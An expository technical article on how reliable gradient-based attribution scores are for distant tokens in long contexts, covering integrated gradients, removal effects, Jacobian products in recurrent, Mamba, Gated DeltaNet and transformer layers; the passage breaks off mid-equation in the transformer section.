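# Reliability of gradient attributions over long contexts in models with amplifying dynamics

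## Background: what an attribution score measures

Gradient-based attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a neural network's output. For a language model, they assign each piece of the input text a number called an attribution score. Software usually displays the scores as shades of colour over the text, so a reader can see which passages seem to have contributed to an answer. An auditor might use them to check whether a model took a payment date from the contract it was given, or whether a sentence in an attachment affected its reply.

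Gradient attribution takes little compute because one backward pass through the network scores every token. It may be less reliable for tokens far from the output, because an early token's score depends on a signal that travels back from the output through every computation in between. Over a long input, this signal can shrink or grow by many orders of magnitude. Growth is typical of models with amplifying dynamics, in which small differences become larger, on average, from one step or layer to the next. Whether the resulting score is wrong depends on what it should measure, and the common scores do not all measure the same thing.

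### Tokens, gradients and the chain rule

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a language model replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a stack of layers then updates the vector at each position, partly by drawing in information from earlier positions. A final matrix converts the last position's vector into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which the model uses to pick the next token. It then appends that token to the text and runs again. Context length is the number of tokens the model takes in at once; many current models accept hundreds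 of thousands.

Write $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$, and $F(x)$ for the one output number under study, often the logit of a particular next token. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i}F(x)$ lists how fast $F$ changes with each coordinate of $x_i$. If a tiny vector $\delta$ shifts that embedding and everything else stays put, the output changes by roughly

$$\Delta F \approx \nabla_{x_i}F(x)\cdot\delta .$$

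The estimate is good only within the linear range, meaning the largest change for which the gradient still predicts the output change well. This range may be too narrow to be useful for text. The gradient describes the slope at the starting point, but replacing "March" with "April", or deleting it, moves the input a finite distance from that point.

A network applies many functions in sequence, and the chain rule gives the slope of the whole from the slopes of the parts. If $F$ changes three times as fast as some intermediate quantity, and that quantity changes twice as fast as $x$, then $F$ changes six times as fast as $x$. Where several paths lead from an input to the output, the rule multiplies the slopes along each path and adds the products. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) write a network's gradient as this sum over all paths in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based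 attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm, computes the sum efficiently by working from the output towards the input, and the quantity it carries is called the backward signal. Longer paths multiply more slopes together, so the gradient can shrink or grow with distance.

### The main scores

An embedding has many coordinates, so the gradient for one token is itself a long vector. The simplest score is its length, the gradient norm:

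$$A_i^{\text{norm}} = \lVert \nabla_{x_i}F(x)\rVert .$$

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) gives this number a geometric meaning. Let $J_i$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the model's final hidden vector with respect to the embedding of token $i$, and let $v$ be a direction in the space of that hidden vector. Then $\lVert v^{\mathsf T}J_i\rVert$ is the largest shift along $v$, per unit of nudge, that a tiny nudge to the token's embedding in any direction can cause. If $v$ is the row of the output matrix that belongs to one vocabulary token, the result is the gradient norm of that token's logit. The norm has no sign, and it does not show whether any real replacement word lies in the direction that causes this largest shift.

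Scores for the same text also change with the output being explained. Liu and colleagues used LLaMA-3.2 to attribute two possible next words for one prompt, and found that "liberal" traced back mainly to the token "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South". Ferrando and colleagues note that near-synonyms compete for the same slot in a sentence, so a single logit mixes grammatical fit with meaning. One remedy is to attribute the difference between two logits, which explains why the model preferred one word over the other.

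Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives a signed score, gradient × input:

$$A_i^{\text{g}\times\text{i}} = x_i\cdot\nabla_{x_i}F(x).$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that gradient × input implicitly compares the embedding with a reference point of all zeros. The score is a linear estimate of how the output would differ if the embedding were zero. Anyone who reports it is therefore using that reference point, even if they didn't mean to choose one.

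Integrated gradients makes the reference point explicit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, have the user pick a baseline input $x'$ to stand for the absence of information, for instance zero embeddings in a text model. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

$$A_i^{\text{IG}} = (x_i-x_i')\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i}F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

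In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over steps; Sundararajan and colleagues give a range of 20 to 300 calls to the network. The exact integral has the property of completeness, which means that the scores add up to the output difference between input and baseline:

$$\sum_i A_i^{\text{IG}} = F(x)-F(x').$$

Completeness follows from the chain rule, which gives the rate of change of $F$ along the straight line as a sum of one term per input. Integrating the rate gives the total change in $F$, and integrating each term separately gives that input's score, so the scores add up to the total change. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning, so that a score of 0.3 is 0.3 units of output. A gradient norm is not in units of output, so it is only meaningful for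 comparing tokens. Completeness fixes only the total, not how the method should divide it among the tokens.

Leave-one-out removal needs no gradient. Delete token $i$, run the model again and record the difference:

$$A_i^{\text{LOO}} = F(x)-F(x_{\setminus i}).$$

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied this idea to sentiment classifiers. They erased one word at a time and computed the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words had negative scores because the classifier did better without them. In a review that began "flat, but with a revelatory performance", the word "revelatory" scored −0.90 because the review was negative and the praise for one actor had pushed the model toward the wrong label. The method requires one run of the model per token, so a 100,000-token document needs 100,000 runs.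 The scores also depend on what the experimenter puts in place of the erased token (see "Perturbation methods on long inputs").

Ancona and colleagues show that removing an input by setting it to zero gives a score equal to the input times an average gradient. Gradient × input, removal and integrated gradients therefore all multiply the input by a gradient, but they evaluate that gradient at different points. Gradient × input uses the gradient at the actual input. Removal averages the gradient as one input goes to zero and the others keep their full values. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline averages it as all the inputs go to zero together. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so the three scores agree. They differ when the gradient varies, and in a deep network it varies a great deal.

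### Four questions behind "did this token matter?"

Suppose a model reads a long contract that gives the payment date twice, once on page 2 and again on page 90, and answers "1 March". Let $a$ and $b$ stand for the strength of the two passages, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and let the model's support for its answer be

$$f(a,b)=\min(1,\,a+b).$$

Suppose we want to know whether the passage on page 2 mattered. With both passages in place, $a=b=1$ and $f=1$. One passage is enough for full support, so the second adds nothing. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network that computes $f$ to show how both gradients and single removals can fail.

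**Local sensitivity** is the rate at which the output changes when the input changes by an infinitesimal amount. At $a=b=1$ the sum is 2, well above the cap, so slightly weakening either passage does not change the output. Both gradients and both gradient × input values are correctly 0, because the function is flat at that point.

Sensitivity and contribution can differ even without a flat region. Ancona and colleagues imagine capital after ten years as $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with \$100,000 in the first investment and \$1,000 in the second. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, correctly show that the next dollar would return more in the second investment. But the first investment contributed \$105,000 of the final \$115,000 and the second contributed \$10,000, so ranking them by contribution reverses the order. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*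 (2024) reports the same gap in a regression experiment. For three inputs with linear effects, plain gradients consistently gave a relevance of about one, which is the slope and does not show how much each input added to the prediction.

**Finite effect** is the actual change in the output when someone removes or replaces a passage. Removing page 2 gives $f(0,1)=1$, so its effect is 0. Removing page 90 also has an effect of 0. Removing both gives $f(0,0)=0$, so their joint effect is 1. These results are all correct, but someone who tested only one passage at a time would conclude that the date came from neither page.

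The **share of the difference from a baseline** divides credit between the passages. From the baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients follows the line on which both passages strengthen together. Along this line, $f$ rises with slope 1 in each variable for the first half and is flat for the second, so each passage receives $1\times 0.5=0.5$, and the two shares add up to the full difference of 1. If the baseline is instead $(1,0)$, a contract that already has page 2, the output doesn't change along the line, so both shares are 0.

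The product $f(a,b)=a\times b$, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, helps show what such shares leave out. It can represent two passages that are useful only together, such as a clause that sets a payment term of 30 days and another that gives the invoice date. The table shows this case beside the duplicate passages.

| Measurement at $a=b=1$ | $\min(1,a+b)$: either passage is enough | $a\times b$: the answer needs both |
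|---|---|---|
| Gradient for $a$, for $b$ | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Effect of removing $a$ alone, $b$ alone | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Integrated gradients from the empty baseline gives the same scores to a pair of duplicate passages as to a pair of indispensable halves. Removing one passage at a time distinguishes the two cases, but the individual effects sum to 0 for the duplicates and 2 for the halves, while removing both passages together has an effect of 1 in each case. No formula that gives each passage a single score can fix this, because in the duplicate case the scores would have to be 0 and 0 to predict the single removals but sum to 1 to predict the joint removal. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that, for the methods they compare, the scores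 correctly predict the effect of removing every group of inputs only if the model behaves linearly.

**Total effect** is the change in what the model would go on to write. The function $f$ cannot represent it, because $f$ scores an answer that already exists. Most attribution work does the same. It takes a stored response $y$ with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ and measures how its probability changes when the prompt changes from $C$ to an altered version $\widetilde C$:

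$$\log p(y\mid C)-\log p(y\mid \widetilde C)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log p(y_t\mid C,y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid \widetilde C,y_{<t})\Big].$$

This is fixed-response scoring, in which the model receives the stored earlier tokens $y_{<t}$ at each step, even if it might have generated different ones. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) uses this sum to measure the influence of a span of context. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores single prompt tokens by a similar log ratio, with the token's information removed from the second probability. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) apply fixed-response scoring to whole sentences of a model's written reasoning by deleting sentences and recording the change in the average log probability of each later sentence. They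 call this local causality because it concerns one specific text that a user might have, and they distinguish it from effects on the whole range of texts the model could have produced.

Measuring that wider effect requires generating new text from the model. *Thought Anchors* (2025) does this for sentences in a model's reasoning. It compares 100 continuations that keep a sentence with 100 that resample from just before it, and measures the sentence's importance by the divergence between the two distributions of final answers. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that the content of a removed sentence often reappears later in the new text, so a single removal may not remove the idea. Both papers intervene on the model's own reasoning, but the same comparison is possible for a passage in the prompt.

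A deletion can have a large finite effect on a stored response but little total effect, or the reverse. Suppose an auditor deletes both statements of the payment date from a contract. The stored sentence "Payment is due on 1 March" may become far less probable, which is a large finite effect. Yet if the contract still contains the invoice date and the 30-day term, the model may work out the date and state it in different words. The total effect on the date is then nil. Conversely, a deletion that hardly lowers the probability of the stored tokens can still change one early word choice, after which the new response diverges from the stored one. Fixed-response scoring hides this because it puts the stored word back at every step. "Influence that passes through generated text" discusses how large the gap between the two effects can be.

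### When a score misrepresents

A score misrepresents a token's influence when someone uses it to answer one of the four questions and the true answer is different. The zero gradient in the contract example is an exact measure of local sensitivity, but it is misleading as evidence that page 2 played no part in the answer. The zero from a single removal is misleading in the same way. A computed score can also differ from the value its definition gives, for example because the program took too few steps along the path of integrated gradients.

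This reading partly explains why attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such a disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods share their baseline, path and notion of absence. That seems right, but it can be used to excuse a method that didn't answer the auditor's question. Auditors usually have a particular question in mind, most often about finite effect or total effect. If they were told that a passage had no influence, it is little help to learn that the gradient correctly measured something else.

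Amplifying dynamics widen the gap between what a gradient measures and what happens when a token is deleted. If small differences grow at each step, a gradient over thousands of steps can be enormous and still correct for infinitesimal changes, while the range over which the model is approximately linear becomes far smaller than the distance between any two tokens. Deleting the token might then have a large effect, a small one, or one of the opposite sign. "How gradients shrink or grow along a recurrent memory" explains the mechanism.

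All four questions concern what the model used, which can differ from what a reader would consider relevant. Sarpong and Commey follow established usage in calling a score faithful if it reflects the model's behaviour and plausible if it matches human judgement about the evidence. If a model answers "1 March" because most contracts in its training data have that date, it did not use page 2, and a faithful score for page 2 would be zero even if that looks wrong to a lawyer. Ancona and colleagues warn that people who judge attributions by eye tend to prefer the ones that match their expectations. Sundararajan and colleagues explain why attributions are hard to check. When the highlighted text looks irrelevant, the attribution method may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the model relied on irrelevant text, and a reader cannot tell which from the highlighting alone.

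## How gradients shrink or grow along a recurrent memory

A recurrent model processes text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size set of numbers, called its state, at each token. An early token can affect a late output only through this state, so its influence has to pass through every update in between. This makes recurrent models the simplest setting for studying how distance affects a gradient. Recurrent layers are back in use because the computation they need per token does not grow with the length of the text. Recent open-weight models such as Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 combine them with attention.

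### The product of Jacobians

Let $h_t$ be the state after token $t$, and write the update as $h_t=G(h_{t-1},x_t)$. The step Jacobian $J_t=\partial h_t/\partial h_{t-1}$ describes how a tiny difference in one state changes the next. Let $B_s=\partial h_s/\partial x_s$ describe how token $s$ changes the state when it first arrives. If the output $F$ depends on the final state $h_T$, the chain rule gives

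$$\nabla_{x_s}F = B_s^{\mathsf T}\,J_{s+1}^{\mathsf T}\cdots J_{T-1}^{\mathsf T}\,J_T^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_{h_T}F .$$

Backpropagation starts with the gradient at the final state and multiplies it by one matrix for each token on the way back. To reach a token 1,000 positions before the end, the gradient is multiplied by 1,000 matrices.

The norm of the product, $\lVert J_T\cdots J_{s+1}\rVert$, is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent turns this into an average rate per step:

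$$\lambda_{s\to T}=\frac{1}{T-s}\,\ln\lVert J_T\,J_{T-1}\cdots J_{s+1}\rVert .$$

As the sequence grows without limit, this finite-time exponent becomes the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the long-run rate at which nearby trajectories separate. The same product of Jacobians carries small differences forwards and gradients backwards. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz, 2021) starts from this link and proves that the product vanishes exponentially if the network settles into a stable fixed point or a repeating cycle. In a chaotic network, the product explodes on almost every trajectory, as discussed in "When a large gradient overstates an influence". An auditor's text is finite, so the finite-time exponent is the relevant one, and even a small value can matter. An exponent of 0.01 per token amplifies gradients by a factor of about 22,000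 over 1,000 tokens and about $10^{43}$ over 10,000.

Researchers first encountered this product as an obstacle to training. Sepp Hochreiter analysed it in a 1991 diploma thesis, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published an influential account in 1994. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended the 1994 derivation from a single hidden unit to a full weight matrix. The gradient for the weights is a sum with one term for each past step. If the terms for distant steps vanish, the network cannot learn that a word on page 2 matters on page 90. If they explode, a single update can move the weights much too far. Pascanu and colleagues proposed clipping, which scales a gradient down when its norm passes a threshold. Clipping limits the size of training updates, but the trained network may still amplify differences, so its attribution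 scores can be very large.

### In a linear memory the gradient is the true effect

Take a state that is a single number, with the update

$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1}+x_t ,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad h_T=\sum_{s\le T}a^{\,T-s}x_s .$$

Every step Jacobian equals $a$, and the derivative of the final state with respect to $x_s$ is $a^{T-s}$. At a distance of 1,000 steps,

$$0.99^{1000}\approx 4.3\times10^{-5},\qquad 1.01^{1000}\approx 2.1\times10^{4}.$$

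The parameters differ by 2 per cent and the gradients by a factor of almost 500 million.

The gradient $a^{T-s}$ is exact whether it shrinks or grows with distance, because changing $x_s$ by any amount $\delta$ changes the final state by exactly $a^{T-s}\delta$. Removing the token by setting $x_s$ to zero lowers the state by $a^{T-s}x_s$, which equals both gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline, as in any linear model. A token's score at distance 1,000 therefore matches its actual effect on the output, even when the score is tiny or huge.

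If 1,001 inputs all equal 1, the last 100 supply 63 per cent of the final state when $a=0.99$, and the first 100 supply 63 per cent when $a=1.01$. Rescaling the scores so that near and distant tokens count equally would make correct scores wrong. The only danger here is numerical. In float16, whose smallest positive number is about $6\times10^{-8}$, the gradient for $a=0.99$ rounds to zero after roughly 1,700 steps.

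So a gradient that grows or decays with distance is not evidence of an attribution error. The attribution score mispredicts the effect of a deletion only if the gradient changes between the actual input and the altered one, which happens only in a nonlinear model.

### Why eigenvalues mislead

For a single number, growth depends on whether $a$ exceeds 1 in size. It is tempting to apply the same test to the eigenvalues of a matrix, the factors by which it scales the directions that it does not turn. If the update is $h_t=Mh_{t-1}+x_t$ and every eigenvalue of $M$ is below 1 in size, the powers of $M$ do eventually shrink to zero, but they may grow a great deal first. Consider

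$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&10\\0&0.9\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^n=\begin{pmatrix}0.9^n&10\,n\,0.9^{\,n-1}\\0&0.9^n\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, but the norm of the matrix powers reaches about 39 after nine or ten steps and stays above 1 until step 62.

| Steps $n$ | Norm of $M^n$ | Finite-time exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 38.7 | 0.37 |
| 63 | 0.92 | −0.001 |
| 100 | 0.030 | −0.035 |
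| 1,000 | $1.9\times10^{-42}$ | −0.096 |

The long-run exponent is $\ln 0.9\approx-0.105$, and even after 1,000 steps the finite-time value has not quite reached it. The growth comes from the entry of 10, which feeds the second coordinate into the first. A signal can cross from the second coordinate to the first at any of $n$ steps, and at first the number of possible crossings grows faster than the signal fades.

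A token's effect depends on which coordinate it enters through as well as how far back it is. After ten steps, a token that enters through the second coordinate has a 39-fold effect on the first coordinate, compared with only 0.35-fold for a token that enters through the first. This system is also linear, so both numbers are true effects.

Temporary growth of this kind requires a non-normal matrix, one that does not commute with its transpose. Symmetric and orthogonal matrices are normal, and their norm equals the size of their largest eigenvalue. *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (2019) points out that a non-normal matrix with all its eigenvalues on the unit circle has a norm above 1, although its powers grow only polynomially. In *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* (2019), a signal entering a chain of $N$ units grows for a time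 proportional to $N$ before it dies out, which lets the chain hold far more of a noisy signal than a normal network can. *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* (2018) shows that the stability of a continuous-time network depends on the eigenvalues of its connectivity matrix, while temporary growth depends on those of the matrix's symmetric part, so a stable network can still have temporary growth.

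The distinction also exposes a slip in the standard account of vanishing gradients. Pascanu and colleagues give a sufficient condition for gradients to vanish in a nonlinear network, namely that the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent weight matrix is below $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for tanh). But their proof bounds the norm of each Jacobian, and the norm equals the largest singular value, which can be much larger than any eigenvalue. The argument works if the condition is on the singular value. With the eigenvalue it can fail. The weight matrix

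$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\-2&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

has only zero eigenvalues. If the second unit saturates, so that its slope is nearly 0 while the first unit keeps a slope of 1, the second column drops out of the Jacobian. What remains has an eigenvalue of 2, and it doubles a difference in the first unit at each step for as long as the network stays there.

### Gated memories

Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to stop gradients from vanishing. As *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains, its memory cells have a connection to themselves with a fixed weight of one, and one multiplied by itself 1,000 times is still one. Later versions replaced the fixed weight with a forget gate $f_t$ between 0 and 1:

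$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t .$$

Here $c_t$ is the cell state, $g_t$ is the new content, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it to add, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If the gates were constants, this path could only preserve a signal or shrink it. After 1,000 steps, a forget gate of 0.999 leaves 37 per cent of the signal, and a gate of 0.9 leaves a fraction of about $10^{-46}$.

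The gates of an LSTM are not constants, because they depend on the previous output and so on the previous cell state. For one cell,

$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-1}} = f_t + c_{t-1}\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial c_{t-1}}+\frac{\partial (i_t g_t)}{\partial c_{t-1}} .$$

Suppose the cell holds the value 1, its forget gate is at 0.5, its output gate is fully open, and the weight from its output to its own forget gate is 8. The second term is then about 0.84, and the first two terms add up to 1.34. The cell therefore amplifies small differences at that step even though its forget gate is only half open. The opposite failure occurs when an LSTM uses a distant token whose gradient has nearly vanished ("When a small gradient hides a real influence").

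State-space models such as Mamba remove this feedback. Their update is

$$h_t=a_t\odot h_{t-1}+u_t,\qquad a_t=\exp(\Delta_t A),$$

where $A$ is negative and the step size $\Delta_t$ is positive, so every entry of $a_t$ lies between 0 and 1. The layer computes $a_t$ and $u_t$ from its input at the current position and a few positions before it, and never from its own state. As Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, point out, the state Jacobian is therefore diagonal, non-negative and independent of the state, whereas the gates of an LSTM depend on the state. A product of such matrices can't grow even temporarily. It equals $\exp(A\sum_k\Delta_k)$, so a signal's survival depends on the sum of the step sizes since it entered.

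*Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024) proves that the maximal Lyapunov exponent of a Mamba block is never positive. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that the derivative of a layer's late output with respect to an early input falls at least exponentially with the distance between them, at a rate that depends on the layer's largest decay factor. The decay factor is also at most 1 in Mamba-2, GLA, HGRN2 and the other linear-time layers whose decay formulas Qin, Shen and Zhong (2025) compare in *Elucidating the Design Space of Decay in Linear Attention*.

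A token can still have a large derivative through its own gate. Leaving out the few neighbouring positions, the derivative within one channel is

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_s}=\Big(\prod_{t=s+1}^{T}a_t\Big)\left(\frac{\partial u_s}{\partial x_s}+h_{s-1}\frac{\partial a_s}{\partial x_s}\right).$$

The last term covers what the token causes the layer to erase. It is large when the state already holds a lot, but it enters only once, so it does not compound with distance.

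### The delta rule

Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in the Qwen models, stores a matrix $S_t$ that works as a lookup table. Each token supplies a key vector $k_t$, which serves as an address, and a value vector $v_t$ to store there. The update is

$$S_t=\alpha_t\,(I-\beta_t k_tk_t^{\mathsf T})\,S_{t-1}+\beta_t k_tv_t^{\mathsf T}.$$

The gate $\alpha_t$ scales down the whole table. The bracketed term erases a fraction $\beta_t$ of what the table holds under the current key, and the last term writes the new value.

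*MIRA* (2026) derives that the matrix multiplying the old state has eigenvalue $\alpha_t(1-\beta_t)$ along the key and $\alpha_t$ in every other direction. Because the matrix is symmetric, its norm is $\alpha_t$. The norm of a product cannot exceed the product of the norms, so the direct path only shrinks signals, even though the keys change from token to token and the matrices do not commute. This depends on the keys having length one. *Design Principles for Sequence Models via Coefficient Dynamics* (2025) warns that without normalisation the eigenvalues can fall outside the unit circle. For instance, with $\alpha_t=\beta_t=1$ and a key of squared length 3, the eigenvalue along the key is −2.

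Newer variants give up some of this protection. Kimi Delta Attention lets each key channel fade at its own rate, which is harmless, because its transition matrix is a product of two factors that each have norm at most 1. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, go further and replace $\beta_t$ in the erase term with a separate gate $b_t$ for each key channel, so the erase matrix becomes $I-k_t(b_t\odot k_t)^{\mathsf T}$. This matrix is not symmetric, and products of such matrices can grow. Take two channels and alternate between the key $(\sqrt{0.2},\sqrt{0.8})$ with gates $(1,0)$ and the key $(\sqrt{0.8},\sqrt{0.2})$ with gates $(0,1)$. The two erase matrices and their product are

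$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0\\-0.4&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.4\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.32\\-0.4&0.96\end{pmatrix}.$$

The product has an eigenvalue of about 1.25, so a difference can grow by 25 per cent every two tokens unless the fading gate removes more than about 10 per cent per token. The formula permits this, but it doesn't show whether trained gates ever fall into such a pattern. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FG2-GDN*, also use channel-wise gates but keep the erase term symmetric, mainly to reuse a fast training algorithm. The symmetry also preserves the bound on the norm. They note that RWKV-7, another recurrent language model, has an erase term without this symmetry.

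### Growth across layers

A language model stacks dozens of these layers, and a bound on each layer does not bound the stack as tightly. Suppose two layers both use the scalar update with $a=0.99$, and the second takes the state of the first as its input. A signal can move up to the second layer at any position along the way, so the second state responds to an input at distance $d$ with strength $(d+1)\,0.99^{d}$. The response climbs to about 37 at a distance of 99. At 1,000 it is 0.043, a thousand times what one layer gives. If we put the two states into one vector, the joint update matrix is

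$$\begin{pmatrix}0.99&0\\0.99&0.99\end{pmatrix},$$

which is non-normal in the same way as $M$ above, although each layer on its own has no temporary growth.

In a trained model, a lower layer also sets the gates, keys and values of the layers above it, so an early token can change how much a higher layer forgets hundreds of positions later. Normalisation between layers also magnifies differences between small vectors, because it divides each vector by its size. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) found mean influence scores 5 to 11 times higher in the late layers of three Mamba models than in the early ones. This is consistent with a build-up over depth, but it does not separate the effect of depth from that of distance.

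The growth is limited because, within a pass over a fixed text, influence between layers runs only upwards, so a lower layer at the next token does not depend on a higher layer at this one. If every layer's own memory fades, the growth in the stack is temporary. Xie and Alanwar prove a version of this for stacks of Mamba-type layers. Small enough perturbations, even at every position at once, change the output by less than a fixed multiple of their size, however long the text is. They add that the multiple may be extremely large, so the theorem rules out endless growth but not large gradients. LSTMs have no such guarantee. Influence also stops running only upwards once a model reads tokens it has generated, which is covered in "Influence that passes through generated text".

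### How far back trained models reach

Measured gradients follow the theory closely. Wang and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the derivative against distance for Mamba models of several sizes and found nearly straight lines, both before and during training. They also tested finite changes by adding noise to the inputs of models that classify images from a sequence of 1,024 pixels. Noise in the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67 to 13 per cent, while noise in the first 32 cut it only to 66 per cent. A transformer lost more from noise at the start than at the end. In this experiment, Mamba's early inputs had both small gradients and small effects on accuracy, as they would in a linear memory.

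How far back a Mamba model's memory reaches depends largely on the length of its training texts. In *DeciMamba*, Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) computed how much weight each early input has in a Mamba layer's last output, treating the gates as fixed. In a 130-million-parameter model they trained on 2,000-token texts, the weights covered a whole 2,000-token text, but on a 16,000-token text the weights of the first tokens vanished before the end. In *LongMamba*, Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that most channels of such a model have short memories, whatever the length of the text. A minority, which they call global channels, spanned the 2,000 training tokens but not 16,000.

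Ye and colleagues then changed the global channels to skip tokens with small step sizes, so those tokens no longer decayed the memory. Accuracy on long-document tasks rose to up to 4.8 times that of the unmodified models. This is better evidence that decay caused the failures than the weights alone. Weights computed with fixed gates do not show the full effect of deleting a token, because deletion also changes the gates of later tokens in the layers above. Attribution methods such as MambaLRP must also handle this dependence of the gates on earlier tokens ("Integrated gradients and methods that propagate finite changes").

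Memory length varies widely within recent hybrid models. *GateSight* (2026) measured the half-lives of 2,304 Gated DeltaNet heads in Qwen3.8-27B, where a half-life is the number of tokens over which a head's gate halves what it has stored. Half-lives ran from under 5 tokens to over 1,000, with a median of about 24. At the median, a stored value keeps about $3\times10^{-13}$ of its strength after 1,000 tokens. The ranking of heads hardly changed across sets of documents, so half-life depends mostly on the trained head, not the text. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) found a similar split in a much smaller design, where six heads kept information for 1 to 3 tokens and nine for 5 to 322.

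*FlashQLA* (2026) examined the other end of the range by measuring the distance over which a head's gates reduce a signal to $e^{-10}$, close to the $4\times10^{-5}$ of the scalar example. On inputs of 32,000 tokens, this distance was under 8,000 tokens for 67 per cent of the heads in Qwen3.8-27B and 81 per cent in the larger Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. These figures count only the gates' decay, and the delta rule erases more of the signal. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) describes a way to adjust the gates in a finished model, using one multiplier per recurrent head (288 in Qwen3.5-2B) to shorten or lengthen each half-life by a chosen factor.

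A long half-life helps only if the token's information enters a direction that lasts. In *SpectralShift*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) multiplied the transition matrices of a pure Gated DeltaNet model between a planted fact and the question about it. They then took the logarithm of each singular value of the product and divided it by the distance, which gives the finite-time Lyapunov exponent for each direction. At a distance of 6,535 tokens, 18 heads had at least one direction that kept more than $1/e$ of its strength, yet only about 10 per cent of the planted fact's key lay in such directions. Rescaling the part of the model that sets the fading gates raised that share to 15 per cent and the average retrieval score from 8.6 to 32.9. Two tokens equally far from the end can therefore have very different gradients in the same head, and the half-life alone is not enough to tell which token's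 information survived.

All these distances are for recurrent routes. Qwen3.8-27B also has 16 attention layers, which let information from an early position reach a late one without passing through the recurrent updates in between.

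## How distance affects gradients in transformers

Attention links any two positions directly, so the backward signal does not have to pass through every token in between. Each transformer layer contains several attention heads. At position $j$, a head compares a query vector with a key vector from every position up to and including $j$. A softmax turns the comparison scores into weights $\alpha_{jk}$ that add up to 1, and the head returns the weighted average of the value vectors at those positions. The causal mask sets the weights on later positions to zero. A residual connection adds the heads' output to the vector already at position $j$. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately, with its own residual connection, and normalisation steps rescale the vectors that enter each block.

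In a recurrent layer, a gradient that travels back 1,000 tokens is a product of 1,000 Jacobians. In a transformer with 32 layers, the gradient is a sum over many paths, each with 32 factors regardless of distance. If every factor were 1.1, one path would amplify the gradient about 21-fold, while the recurrent layer would amplify it about $10^{41}$-fold.

The number of paths grows with distance. At each layer a signal can stay at its position or move to any later one, so a token at distance $d$ from the end has $\binom{d+L-1}{L-1}$ paths through $L$ layers. At a distance of 1,000 tokens, a model with 32 layers has about $2\times10^{59}$ paths. The gradient depends on the weights of these paths.

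### The over-squashing bound

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, derive an upper limit on this gradient. They take the term over-squashing from research on graph neural networks, where it means the loss of information that has to pass through a bottleneck. Let $y_n$ be the final vector at the last position and $x_i$ the embedding of token $i$. Then

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial x_i}\right\rVert\le C\sum_{i=k_0\le k_1\le\dots\le k_L=n}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}_{k_\ell k_{\ell-1}},\qquad \bar\alpha^{(\ell)}_{jk}=\frac{\alpha^{(\ell)}_{jk}}{\beta^{(\ell)}}+\delta_{jk}.$$

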